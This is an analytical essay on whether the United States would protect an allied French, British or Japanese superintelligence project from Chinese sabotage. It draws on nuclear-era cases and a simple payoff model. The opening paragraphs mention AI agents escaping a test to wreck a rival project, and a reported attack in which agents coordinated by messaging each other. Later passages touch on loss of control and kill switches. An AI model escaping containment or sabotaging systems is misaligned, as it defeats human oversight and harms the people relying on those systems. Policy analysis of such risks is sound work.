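No government appears to have ordered any of this. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private company's conduct only if it directed or controlled the company, or adopted the act as its own. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and wrecked the French project, Beijing might truthfully deny responsibility, but it could also order an attack and blame a faulty test.

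The best evidence about the Hugging Face attack came from inside OpenAI, where investigators could study the agents' messages to each other. French investigators could not expect the same access to a Chinese company. France could also blame China by mistake. If agents from an American laboratory in California damaged the French project a week after Beijing had threatened it, Paris would almost certainly suspect China and might ask Washington to defend it.

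### How much the clauses require

When the French president asks for a commitment, Beijing has only made a threat, and a threat does not trigger any of the mutual defence clauses. Under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, France could call for consultations as soon as it believed its security was threatened. Japan has a similar right under its treaty. The allies would have to listen but would not have to agree on anything. In September, Kallas described Article 4 as "just consultations".

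After an attack on France that was plainly an armed attack, the United States would be legally obliged to assist. It could choose between war, sanctions, extra air defences and intelligence, so long as it could argue in good faith that its choice was what restoring security required. After a lesser attack it would have no duty to assist, but could still impose sanctions or expel diplomats, as it could after the cyberattack on Albania. Outside the treaty area it would also have no duty to assist, but could respond in the same ways, and could even use force if the host country had suffered an armed attack and asked for help.

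The treaties therefore allow the United States to respond to nearly all of these incidents but never require a particular response. The Article 5 duty to assist concerns only the security of the North Atlantic area, so it would not oblige the United States to help rebuild the project.

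## What the cases share and where the patron's interests conflict

In nine historical cases, a powerful state had to decide how to treat another country's project when others wanted it stopped. The United States was the patron in five of them. It was not China's patron in 1969, but it was in a similar position because the Soviet Union asked how it would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

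| Case | Who threatened | The patron's stake | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | The Soviet Union, against Britain and France | United States: Arab goodwill, and the safety of Western Europe | Stopped the expedition, but committed to defend the allies' home territory | Britain and France withdrew, and no Soviet attack came |
| French bomb, 1961–63 | Nobody openly | United States: control over nuclear war, and a Germany without the bomb | Tried to stop the programme by refusing help, while promising to defend France | France built its force |
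| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered a strike | Soviet Union: its standing among communist parties | Stood aside, without giving permission | No strike, and China tested a bomb |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union | United States (not a patron): the balance between the communist powers | Gave a mild warning | No strike, and China agreed to border talks |
| South Korea, 1974–76 | Nobody openly | United States: stability in East Asia | Stopped the programme | Park gave up the French plant, then suspended weapons work |
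| Taiwan, 1972–88 | Nobody openly | United States: relations with Beijing | Stopped the programme, several times | The reactor closed for good |
| Pakistan, 1984 | American officials expected an Indian strike | United States: the war in Afghanistan | Warned India, and pressed Pakistan to limit enrichment | No strike, and Pakistan built a bomb |
| North Korea, 2017 | The United States | China: the survival of the regime | In a state newspaper, stood aside over a limited strike but committed to defend the regime | No strike |
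| Iran, 2025–26 | Israel and the United States | Russia and China: a useful partner | Stood aside, with protests | Repeated attacks |

### The pattern and its exceptions

No patron publicly promised to defend an ally's nuclear programme. General Gruenther's 1956 promise covered the home territory of Britain and France, and the Chinese editorials covered the government in Pyongyang. American officials came closest with a draft offer to Pakistan in 1984, but it depended on inspections at Kahuta.

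In all five cases where the United States was the patron, it opposed what its ally was doing. Britain and France gave way at Suez, and so did South Korea and Taiwan over their nuclear work. France kept its bomb programme because it could manage without American help, and Pakistan kept its own because Washington needed its help in the Afghan war. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin 2015) finds more broadly that the United States has tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons among "friend and foe alike", partly to keep its own freedom of action.

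The main exception is Nixon's secret help for the French nuclear force, which came when it was too late to stop France from building one. An ally that reached superintelligence before the Americans had decided what to do might get similar help.

Patrons also refused to act jointly with the rival. Eisenhower rejected Bulganin's proposal in 1956, and Khrushchev did not take up Harriman's approach in 1963. In the 1970s, according to the political scientist Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the Soviet Union detected apparent preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help attack the plant involved, but Washington declined. Refusing to help does not always prevent an attack. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a Syrian reactor. Bush refused because he expected "severe blowback", and Israel bombed the reactor alone.

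A rival threatened or considered an attack in six of the nine cases, but only Iran, which had no defence pact with its partners, was attacked. The other rivals held back mostly for reasons of their own, not because their targets had firmer patrons. Kennedy and Johnson feared a war with China, and India feared for its own nuclear plants.

In the decades Fuhrmann covers, every country without nuclear weapons whose nuclear sites were attacked had a non-democratic government. He thinks democracies seem less threatening because courts and legislatures restrain their leaders. This pattern might reassure Paris, London and Tokyo, but the attackers on his list were mostly democracies, the exceptions being Iran and Iraq, which bombed each other's reactors during their war. The list gives no evidence that an elected government would reassure Beijing.

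### Cases that nobody can count

The table includes only cases that became public and whose outcome is known. If an American president privately warned a rival to leave an ally's laboratory alone, and the rival complied, both governments would have good reason to keep quiet. A successful guarantee could therefore be missing from the record, while failures and quarrels are well documented. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports that two of the writers, Zaidi and Dafoe, similarly warn that the historical record may be biased and that the nuclear age happened only once.

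The table also leaves out allies that never started a programme. Miller (2016), reviewing Gerzhoy's article on alliance coercion in *Article Review 50*, repeats Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Some of the other 15 may have trusted American protection and others may have expected American punishment, so the table could understate the effect of guarantees or of threats. Miller asks why the 12 did not see the pressure coming, and suggests that American threats were not yet credible.

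Nine cases is also a very small sample. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, on a book about nuclear coercion, the political scientist Dan Reiter worried that the book's conclusions rested on only 19 overt nuclear threats. Only the Pakistani case combines an American client, an unfinished programme and a rival that seemed ready to strike it, so one more case like it with a different outcome could change the pattern.

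### Reasons to defend the project

Scholars dispute how much other allies would learn from American inaction over France. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press studied crises from the 1930s to the Cuban missile crisis and concluded that leaders judge a threat mostly by the other side's power and present interests, and hardly at all by whether it kept its word before. If he is right, Tokyo would care more about the number of American ships near Japan than about what happened in France. But Tokyo would also learn about American interests, because inaction would show that Washington did not consider an ally's AI project worth a confrontation.

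Washington also has an interest in discouraging attacks on data centres, because the United States has more of them than any other country. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had bombed Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, according to The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites in both countries were still offline in September.

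Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres have already set a precedent, but a narrow one. Iran was retaliating in a war, and CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes a broader campaign of economic damage that also hit refineries and tourist attractions. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States helped make the sites targets by treating investment in them as a test of loyalty and then using them for its military. A Chinese strike on a French laboratory in peacetime, meant to prevent a technical advance, would set a much broader precedent, because any government could then claim the right to destroy computing capacity that worried it.

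American officials might not want to rule out attacks on data centres altogether. The United States has bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and under the logic of MAIM it would want to be able to do the same to a Chinese project. A president who declared data centres off limits would have to give up that option or explain why the rule protected only allies.

The third interest is in denying China a veto over which American allies can have advanced AI. If a threat from Beijing ended the French project, Beijing could stop the next one the same way, and it might become bolder elsewhere, as Khrushchev seems to have done after Suez. Hatz describes an alternative to MAIM in which Baum and colleagues suggest that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. An American guarantee to France would be such a threat.

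### Reasons to let the project end

A successful French project would end the American lead, at least for a while. Some American strategists want the government to take over AI development and race for a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher (2025) examine this strategy in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, although they think it far too dangerous and would prefer an international halt. They expect a successful American national project to prevent unauthorised development, for example by absorbing friendly projects and blocking adversaries. The United States could offer other countries access to resources and AI capabilities if they joined, or threaten them with sanctions if they didn't.

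Washington could end the French project without destroying it by absorbing it into an American-led effort. French engineers could join that effort, and France could get a share of the results. Paris would probably see this much as de Gaulle saw the offer of Polaris missiles under NATO, because it would gain technology but lose the independence that was the reason for the project.

American officials might also fear that the French would lose control of their system. An example in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why Paris might accept a risk that Washington would not. In the example, an American government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which it considers equally disastrous. A government that cares above all about its own survival will take the smaller risk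 and build.

A French government could reason in the same way. If it feared domination by either superpower, it might think a 10% risk worth taking to avoid that. The United States would share the risk, since an uncontrolled system would not stay in France, but would gain nothing from France escaping American domination. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether to continue the project even if they agreed on every probability.

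Entrapment is another reason for caution, because a guarantee might lead the French to train their system faster or spend less on security. Some political scientists think alliances seldom draw states into wars they do not want. None of the nine cases ended with the United States fighting for an ally's project, but that is partly because American governments were careful not to promise to do so.

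Finally, a French project might undermine an agreement with China. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other is doing the same. If Washington had agreed on limits with Beijing and then protected a French laboratory that ignored them, China could reasonably suspect that the Americans were using France to continue the race. The agreement could collapse even if that suspicion were wrong.

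### A simple model

A small calculation can show how these interests combine. All its numbers are invented and are useful only for showing which assumptions change the answer.

Let *S* be the value to the United States of a French project that survives. It is negative if Washington would rather the project did not exist. *R* is the cost of leaving France undefended after a strike, mostly in lost trust, and *K* is the cost of honouring a guarantee, which could include war. The chance of a Chinese strike is *p* if Washington says nothing and *q* if it gives a guarantee. A project that has ended counts as zero. The expected results are:

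- silence: (1 − *p*) × *S* − *p* × *R*
- a guarantee: (1 − *q*) × *S* − *q* × *K*
- stopping the project: −*H*, where *H* is the cost of making France stop

Suppose the United States mildly dislikes the project, so *S* is −10. Let *R* be 40 and *K* 100, and suppose a guarantee cuts the chance of a strike from 50% to 10%. The expected payoff is then −5 − 20 = −25 with silence and −9 − 10 = −19 with a guarantee. The guarantee is better, even though the United States would prefer the project to fail. But stopping the project is better still if the loss from doing so is less than 19.

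| Assumption | Silence | Guarantee | Stopping is best if *H* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | −25 | −19 | 19 |
| China can deny the sabotage (*R* = 15) | −12.5 | −19 | 12.5 |
| The guarantee deters poorly (*q* = 0.3) | −25 | −37 | 25 |
| Washington fears a loss of control (*S* = −100) | −70 | −100 | 70 |
| Washington expects to share the benefits (*S* = 30) | −5 | 17 | never |

#### Deniable sabotage

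The United States does better by staying silent than by giving the guarantee whenever *R* is below 28. The cost of abandoning France would probably be low after an unexplained fire or a corrupted training run, because Japan and South Korea could not be sure there had been an attack. This gives China a reason to choose deniable sabotage and Washington a reason not to investigate too hard.

Better security could change this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. A missile strike on France would be impossible to ignore, so *R* would rise. If France protected its systems well, American silence after a strike would do the United States more harm, but a strike would also be less likely.

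#### Whether a guarantee deters

With the starting numbers, a guarantee is better than silence only if it reduces the chance of a strike to below about 17%. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* gives some reason to doubt that it would. It covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country struck, or seriously considered striking, another's nuclear sites. Likely retaliation by the target and international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers, who would accept substantial consequences if they saw a serious enough threat.

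Their finding concerns retaliation by the country under attack, usually a weak one, so it does not directly test a superpower's guarantee. Fuhrmann's chapter also mentions governments that held back because of the consequences they expected, including the United States in the cases of China and North Korea. Still, the finding points to a problem with any guarantee. China would be most determined to strike when it most feared the French project, and that threat is what would lead Paris to ask for a guarantee. The relevant *q* is therefore the one for a frightened China, which could be much higher than 10%.

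#### When the patron is afraid too

If Washington feared a loss of control, the guarantee would be the worst choice, because it would protect the project that might cause one. Silence would be better, since China might remove the danger. Stopping the project would be better than either, unless stopping it cost more than 70. American conduct towards South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s fits this result.

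If the theory in Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* is right, Washington would have to reassure France as well as threaten it, so *H* includes that reassurance as well as the quarrel. Miller objects that it is unclear how much reassurance is enough. West Germany had large numbers of American troops, yet it showed renewed interest in nuclear weapons after Johnson dropped the multilateral force. If France gave up its project, Washington might have to keep reassuring it for years.

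The attempt might also fail, as Kennedy's did. Suppose Washington has an even chance of making France stop, and will give France a guarantee if the attempt fails. With the starting numbers, the attempt is then worthwhile only if Washington loses less than 9.5 by making it, half the previous limit.

The model assumes that a strike would end the project permanently, although France might rebuild, and that Washington would keep its promise. It omits warnings, which would probably deter less than a guarantee but be less damaging to abandon. It also omits any gain from an agreement with Beijing, which could make joint action more attractive than it was in the historical cases.

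### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Most of the evidence comes from nuclear history, so it matters how closely an AI project resembles a nuclear weapons programme. Hatz lists several differences that researchers often mention, including AI's basis in software, its speed, the role of private companies and the lack of agreement about its dangers. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because it shows which policies would not work. Some of these differences would make a patron more likely to protect an ally's project and others less likely, and some matter more than others.

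#### Private companies

Governments ran the nuclear programmes in the table, so Washington could put its demands to the leaders who controlled them. A company like Mistral has shareholders, customers and employees who can leave. The French president might need a new law to order it to stop, or could claim to need one. But Washington could also put pressure on the company without confronting the French state, by threatening its access to American customers or encouraging an American firm to buy it, though Paris could block the sale.

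Private ownership might also make a guarantee harder to justify. An American president would find it easier to ask voters to risk war for France than for a French company that competes with OpenAI. This objection weakens if American companies own part of the project or supply most of its equipment, since a strike would then damage American property.

#### Civilian uses

Reagan could draw a line between civilian and military uranium work by asking Zia to stay below 5% enrichment. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that no such line exists in AI, because civilian and military systems are the same technology put to different uses. *The Manhattan Trap*, however, claims that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy.

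Both claims may hold at different stages. A training run that used most of a country's processors would look different from ordinary commercial work, and governments could perhaps agree to limit it. But nobody could tell from a finished model's design whether its owner meant to use it for drug research or for cyberattacks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which compares training a model to enriching uranium, concedes that enriched uranium has far fewer likely uses than a highly capable model. This makes a compromise like the one Reagan wanted harder to define, and it lets France truthfully call its project civilian.

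A civilian purpose does not guarantee safety from attack. Osiraq, the Iraqi reactor that Israel destroyed in 1981, was officially civilian. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors were monitoring it. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Fuhrmann notes that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions specifically prohibits attacks on nuclear plants. Data centres have only the general protection that the laws of war give to civilian property.

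#### American processors

Washington has more control over the supplies for an allied AI project than it ever had over nuclear technology. France could make its own plutonium, and South Korea could look for reactors elsewhere. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods with both civilian and nuclear uses that the main suppliers' group controls, whereas advanced AI processors come overwhelmingly from a single American company. In the model, Washington's greater control lowers *H* and raises the chance that an attempt to stop the project would succeed, so Washington would probably choose to stop an ally more often than the nuclear cases suggest.

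That control weakens over time. Processors that France has already installed keep working, and a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. According to the same study, publishing a model's trained parameters has no obvious nuclear parallel. Once France had done that, stopping or bombing the project would achieve little.

#### Time

Washington spent more than two years getting Park to suspend his nuclear programme, and sixteen years on Taiwan's. American officials considered asking Park for a delay of two or three years, which would be as bad as cancellation for a French superintelligence project months from the frontier. Leaders would also have less time than in the nuclear disputes to exchange envoys, correct mistaken intelligence or find a compromise that let the other side save face.

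Short timescales probably make silence more likely, because a president who is still undecided when the strike comes has in effect said nothing. They also favour measures that Washington can take at once, such as a public warning, over a ban on new processors, which may take months to slow a project that already has most of what it needs.

#### The size of the prize

An ally's bomb never threatened American supremacy, because France, South Korea and Pakistan could hope for only a few dozen or a few hundred warheads while the United States had thousands. A French superintelligence, however, might be stronger than anything the Americans had. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a system would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents. If a French system did both, France would no longer need American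 protection, and the United States might need French goodwill.

No patron in the table faced that possibility. It could make American officials much more hostile to an ally's project than Kennedy was to the French bomb, because they would be defending their own position as well as their control over a war. It could also make them much more willing to protect the project, if a Chinese system would otherwise have no rival and France agreed to share. In the model, *S* could then be far above or below the range of −100 to 30, and whether Washington trusted Paris would matter much more than the downsides of a quarrel or a guarantee.

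After Hiroshima, every government knew what a nuclear weapon could do, but Washington, Paris and Beijing might disagree about whether the French system was a superintelligence, a good commercial product or a failure. An American president who thought the claims exaggerated would see little reason either to risk war for the project or to stop it. He would probably do nothing unless Beijing believed the claims and acted against the project.

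## A French, a British and a Japanese project

Suppose that a French, British or Japanese project is a few months from matching the best American systems when Beijing threatens to wreck it. Washington does not trust the three governments equally, and it has military bases in Britain and Japan but none in France.

The table gives odds for Washington's main response in the first weeks after the threat. These odds are guesses, because no ally has been in this position. Washington would almost certainly repeat its promise to defend the ally's territory, whatever it did about the project.

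| Response | France | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to defend the programme | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Warn the rival off | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Stand aside | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Stop the programme itself | 40% | 35% | 20% |
| Act jointly with the rival | 10% | 5% | 10% |

### France

Washington's best means of stopping a French project is to withhold processors. Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Electricity is less of a constraint. Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026) reproduces a post from before the December summit in which Macron wrote that data centre projects in France had reserved 25 gigawatts of power, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025. The allied project that Leicht describes would need 5 to 6 gigawatts.

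France could therefore supply the electricity for such a project but could not equip it with European processors. The French chip designer SiPearl and the Dutch company Axelera AI are preparing a server together, according to IO+'s *France and the Netherlands want EU to build its own AI hardware* (2026). Axelera's chips mainly run models that are already trained, so they would not replace Nvidia's for training a new one.

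France's other ties to Washington are looser than Britain's or Japan's. American forces left in 1967 on de Gaulle's orders. France exchanges intelligence with the United States but does not belong to the Five Eyes, the close intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica before giving way in June, and it did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November.

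Relations suffered in January 2026, when President Trump demanded that Denmark sell Greenland and threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him, including France and Britain. He dropped the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general. The French already doubted American promises, and then they saw a president use economic threats to try to take an ally's territory. Banning processor sales to France would be a milder step than that.

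#### Nuclear weapons and a data centre

Only the French president can order the use of France's nuclear weapons, and French doctrine reserves them for threats to the country's *vital interests*. Presidents keep the term vague so that an enemy cannot tell how far it can safely go. In 2006 Jacques Chirac suggested that strategic supplies and the defence of allies might count. A future president could extend the term to a frontier AI project in a speech.

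Macron set out France's current nuclear policy on 2 March 2026 at a submarine base in Brittany. Under what he called "forward deterrence", France may temporarily send nuclear-armed aircraft to allied countries, and it had begun nuclear talks with eight of them, including Britain and Germany, according to AP's *Inside Macron’s new deterrence strategy* (2026). He repeated that France's vital interests extend beyond its borders, but refused to share the decision to use nuclear weapons. France will also build more warheads, for the first time since 1992, and stop saying how many it has, according to Atlantic Council's *What Macron’s changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security*. It had about 290 warheads at the time of the speech.

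By October the initiative had ten partners, and British Typhoon fighters had escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear mission, according to EconoTimes' *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent* describes plans for shared early warning and intelligence, which could eventually help France trace a missile without American help, though probably not a cyberattack. Most recently, on 3 December, the Élysée published a joint statement on closer cooperation with Denmark, from which Trump had demanded Greenland.

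Macron gave China's growing arsenal as one reason for the change, but most of the policy concerns Europe. French aircraft in Poland or Denmark could threaten Russia but could not reach China, so France would have to rely on its submarines to threaten China.

Beijing would also have to believe that France might use its nuclear weapons in response to an attack on a data centre. Gallois's argument that a weak country can deter a strong one offers a rough test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that French weapons could do damage of 500 to China and that wrecking the project is worth 10 to China. Any chance of retaliation above 2% would then be enough to deter China. If China came to think that the project would decide which country dominated the world, wrecking it might be worth 200, and the chance would have to be above 40%. Any French president would struggle to convince Beijing that the chance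 was that high, because China has several hundred warheads of its own and could destroy Paris in return.

Hardly anyone would believe a French threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a corrupted training run, but the threat would be easier to believe after a missile strike that killed many people. France's nuclear force would therefore make a missile attack on the project less likely and push Beijing towards sabotage that it could deny, which is also the kind of attack Washington could most easily ignore.

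France could not rely on this force to replace American protection either. *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, judges that forward deterrence can succeed only if NATO's nuclear arrangements continue. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, warns that poor coordination with NATO could confuse enemies and make allies anxious about the American commitment. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (2026) examines another risk, French politics. Macron cannot stand in the presidential election of spring 2027, so a successor would decide whether a laboratory was a vital interest.

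#### The likeliest response to a French project

Washington would probably try to stop a French project, mainly by withholding processors and American AI services. France would build it mainly to be independent of American suppliers, so the United States could expect only a small share of the benefits. American officials would probably distrust French aims, as McNamara did in 1962. France would lose less than Britain if relations with the United States broke down, so Washington might well fail to stop the project.

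However, a ban on new processors might come too late, and a president unwilling to risk war for the project might then say nothing. It is therefore fairly certain that Washington would not promise to defend a French project, but only slightly more likely than not that it would rather stop the project than stand aside.

### Britain

Britain would find it harder to build a project without American participation. DeepMind, its best-known laboratory, has belonged to Google since 2014. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, calls the sale a major strategic loss. DeepMind is still legally a British company, so the government could in theory take control of it, but Washington would see that as the seizure of American property. Even a state laboratory would need American hardware. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, contains 5,448 Nvidia processors, more than Mistral used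 to train Large 4.

Roughly 10,000 American military personnel live in Britain, mostly at air bases in eastern England. The two countries' signals intelligence agencies share much of what they collect, so American officials would probably know more about a British project than a French one, and worry less about it. They could also warn London of a Chinese operation without first deciding whether to trust the British with the source.

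Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration. The text endorses "building trusted capabilities across the participants", according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), but does not promise protection. A British prime minister, unlike a French president, could quote that phrase to defend a national project. But Britain was on Trump's tariff list over Greenland, so its close relationship with the United States does not exempt it from American threats.

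#### British nuclear forces

Britain's four nuclear-armed submarines carry British warheads on American Trident missiles drawn from a stock that the US Navy maintains in Georgia. The prime minister can order a launch without American permission, but the force would decline over some years if American maintenance stopped.

Britain assigns its nuclear force to the defence of NATO and says it would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its allies. In its 2021 security review, the government reserved the right to reconsider its promise not to use them against non-nuclear states if new technologies had effects comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. That promise never covered China, but the wording shows that officials had considered a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. Sabotage of a data centre would fall far short of that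 threshold unless it also disabled something like the national power grid.

In July 2025 Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their independent nuclear forces, according to Mediafax's *Macron anunță că Franța își mărește arsenalul nuclear*. The agreement gives Britain a nuclear partner besides the United States, but Britain still relies on American missiles.

#### The likeliest response to a British project

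The best precedent is the 1962 Nassau agreement, in which Kennedy gave Macmillan the missiles he wanted on terms that tied Britain's nuclear force to NATO. An American president could warn Beijing to leave the British project alone and ask London for something in return, such as American staff in the laboratory or a share of the finished model. London would probably accept, because refusing could endanger its access to American intelligence and missiles.

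If London did refuse, Washington would have more ways to stop the project than it would in France. It might also want to absorb the project into an American one, which counts as stopping it even if British engineers kept their jobs. It is fairly certain that the response would be either a warning or an attempt to stop the project, which together have a three-quarters chance. Which of the two is more likely is much less certain and could depend on how much control London was willing to give up.

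### Japan

Japan has no nuclear weapons, and it is the only one of the three countries that China could attack with large forces based on Chinese territory. Its main national AI project, Noetra, has investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, nearly seven times the number of processors Mistral used for Large 4. Brookings points out that the cluster will remain exposed to American jurisdiction. Noetra is building models for robots, factories and logistics, so neither Beijing nor Washington has much reason to fear it. A Japanese superintelligence project would have to be a separate and much larger effort.

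Japan also depends on American companies for cloud services and for access to the best models. Chatham House nevertheless describes Japan's strategy as hedging, because Japan combines foreign systems with Japanese ones in areas where it wants independence. Like Britain, Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration.

In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally. China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan, stopped buying Japanese seafood, and in January 2026 restricted exports of goods with military uses. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had privately advised Takaichi not to provoke Beijing. The Japanese government denied it.

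#### Bases and bombs

More than 50,000 American troops live in Japan. A Chinese missile aimed at a data centre near Tokyo would fly towards the headquarters of the American forces at Yokota and the home port of the US Seventh Fleet at Yokosuka. American commanders would have minutes to decide whether it was aimed at their bases. China would know this, so the troops make a missile strike on a Japanese project riskier than one on a French project, whatever Washington has said about either, though they offer no such protection against malware.

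Japan could also respond to American inaction by building nuclear weapons, which Washington has tried to prevent for decades. It has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home from its civilian nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts eight kilograms as enough for one bomb, so Japan has enough for about a thousand, although it would need time to design and test a weapon. In the model of the patron's interests, leaving an ally undefended would therefore harm the United States more if the ally were Japan than if it were France, which already has the bomb.

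#### The likeliest response to a Japanese project

For Japan, the most likely American response is a warning to Beijing, which could go further than a warning on behalf of France or Britain. In 2014 Barack Obama said publicly that the treaty with Japan covers the Senkaku Islands, and later administrations have repeated this. Tokyo could ask for a similar statement about its laboratory. The comparison is imperfect because the islands are territory rather than a programme, but Obama's statement shows that Washington is sometimes willing to name what it will protect.

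Washington has also tolerated sensitive Japanese technology before. In the 1970s it stopped South Korea from buying a small reprocessing plant while Japan was buying a much larger one. Japan's engineers would probably use American processors and sell through American companies, so a Japanese system would threaten the American lead less than a French one built to replace American systems.

Poor security could weaken American support for a Japanese project. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Chinese military hackers had penetrated Japan's classified defence networks in 2020. If American officials thought Beijing would steal the system as soon as it worked, they might press Tokyo to stop or to move the training to the United States. Washington could also stop protecting the project as part of an agreement with China, as it gave up its treaty with Taiwan for the sake of relations with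 Beijing. But Japan matters far more to the United States than Taiwan did then, and Washington's main response would probably be a warning.

### What an ally could do without American protection

#### A coalition

Washington may treat membership of the joint project that Leicht proposes as disloyal. In August 2026 Reuters reported a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft's main target was China's rival organisation, but it did not name China, and Brookings notes that the wording is broad enough to cover independent efforts by allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

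Brookings recommends a smaller coalition, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share some training runs and build AI for hospitals, power grids and railways. It expects the United States to react even to this, for example by attaching conditions to processor licences or using security ties to discourage members. The coalition would preserve some of its members' independence but would not give them superintelligence.

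#### Threats to the supply chain

Leicht would use Europe's lithography machines to deter Washington from a chip embargo. Europe could threaten Beijing in the same way. Chinese chipmakers use older ASML machines and need the company's parts and engineers to keep them running, so the Netherlands could announce that it would cut off both if China attacked a French laboratory.

The objection is that the United States is already moving to deprive Europe of this threat. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would restrict the sale and servicing of those ASML machines whatever China does. If it passes, the Dutch government could not threaten to withdraw a service that American law had already stopped. This gives France and the Netherlands a reason to oppose the Act apart from ASML's profits.

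#### Deterring every superintelligence project

Alex Amadori and colleagues want the middle powers to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. Members of their proposed agreement would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members. A country that continued dangerous research would face escalating penalties, from tighter export controls to full economic isolation. All members would act together so that the target could not retaliate against one of them alone.

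The agreement would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce more than a quarter of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its people, so the agreement would also need India or several other large countries.

European governments have taken much smaller steps in this direction. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 1 December EU ministers discussed a global safety agreement, and France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said Europe should help shape the rules (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, citing Politico). None of this commits anyone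 to sanctions against the United States.

A country that joined the agreement would have to give up its own project, so joining would protect France only by removing the reason for an attack. The agreement could also make an attack easier to justify. Its members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and in extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. China could make the same claim before bombing a French laboratory.

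#### Accepting dependence

Amadori and colleagues call it a "Vassal's Wager" when a weaker country allies itself with a superpower and hopes the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after winning the race. They object that the weaker country would have almost no influence over whether the winner kept its AI under control.

Chatham House is more favourable to alignment with a superpower. It cites the United Arab Emirates, which gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and enormous investment. It advises governments to put the terms in writing, keep enough engineers of their own to assess foreign systems, and plan how they would leave the arrangement.

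Written terms would help while each side still needed the other, but they would help an ally much less once the United States had superintelligence and no longer needed Dutch machines or Japanese bases. Even before then, alignment with the United States does not guarantee access, as the Fable 5 order showed in June 2026.

#### Bargaining for access

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises the allies not to build frontier systems, because they would find it very hard to catch up. It proposes that they instead use their leverage while they still have it, by offering the United States what it needs to stay ahead of China, including chip equipment, data centre sites and diplomatic support. In return they would demand access to the best models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

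Under the proposal, the allies would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead if Washington refused them access. Later, they might demand *kill switches* that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the bargain. This would be a version of MAIM between allies. If the allies still fell far behind, they would press for an American superintelligence designed to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. According to the proposal itself, Washington may find this unacceptable, because a truly binding design would permanently take military power out of human hands.

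The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of the plan, because an ally could hardly make it while asking for protection from a Chinese attack. Japan, for example, could not credibly offer China its best chip equipment if it wanted American forces to stop Chinese missiles. The plan has a better chance if an ally agrees its terms with the United States before China threatens it, and Forethought warns that the allies' leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.
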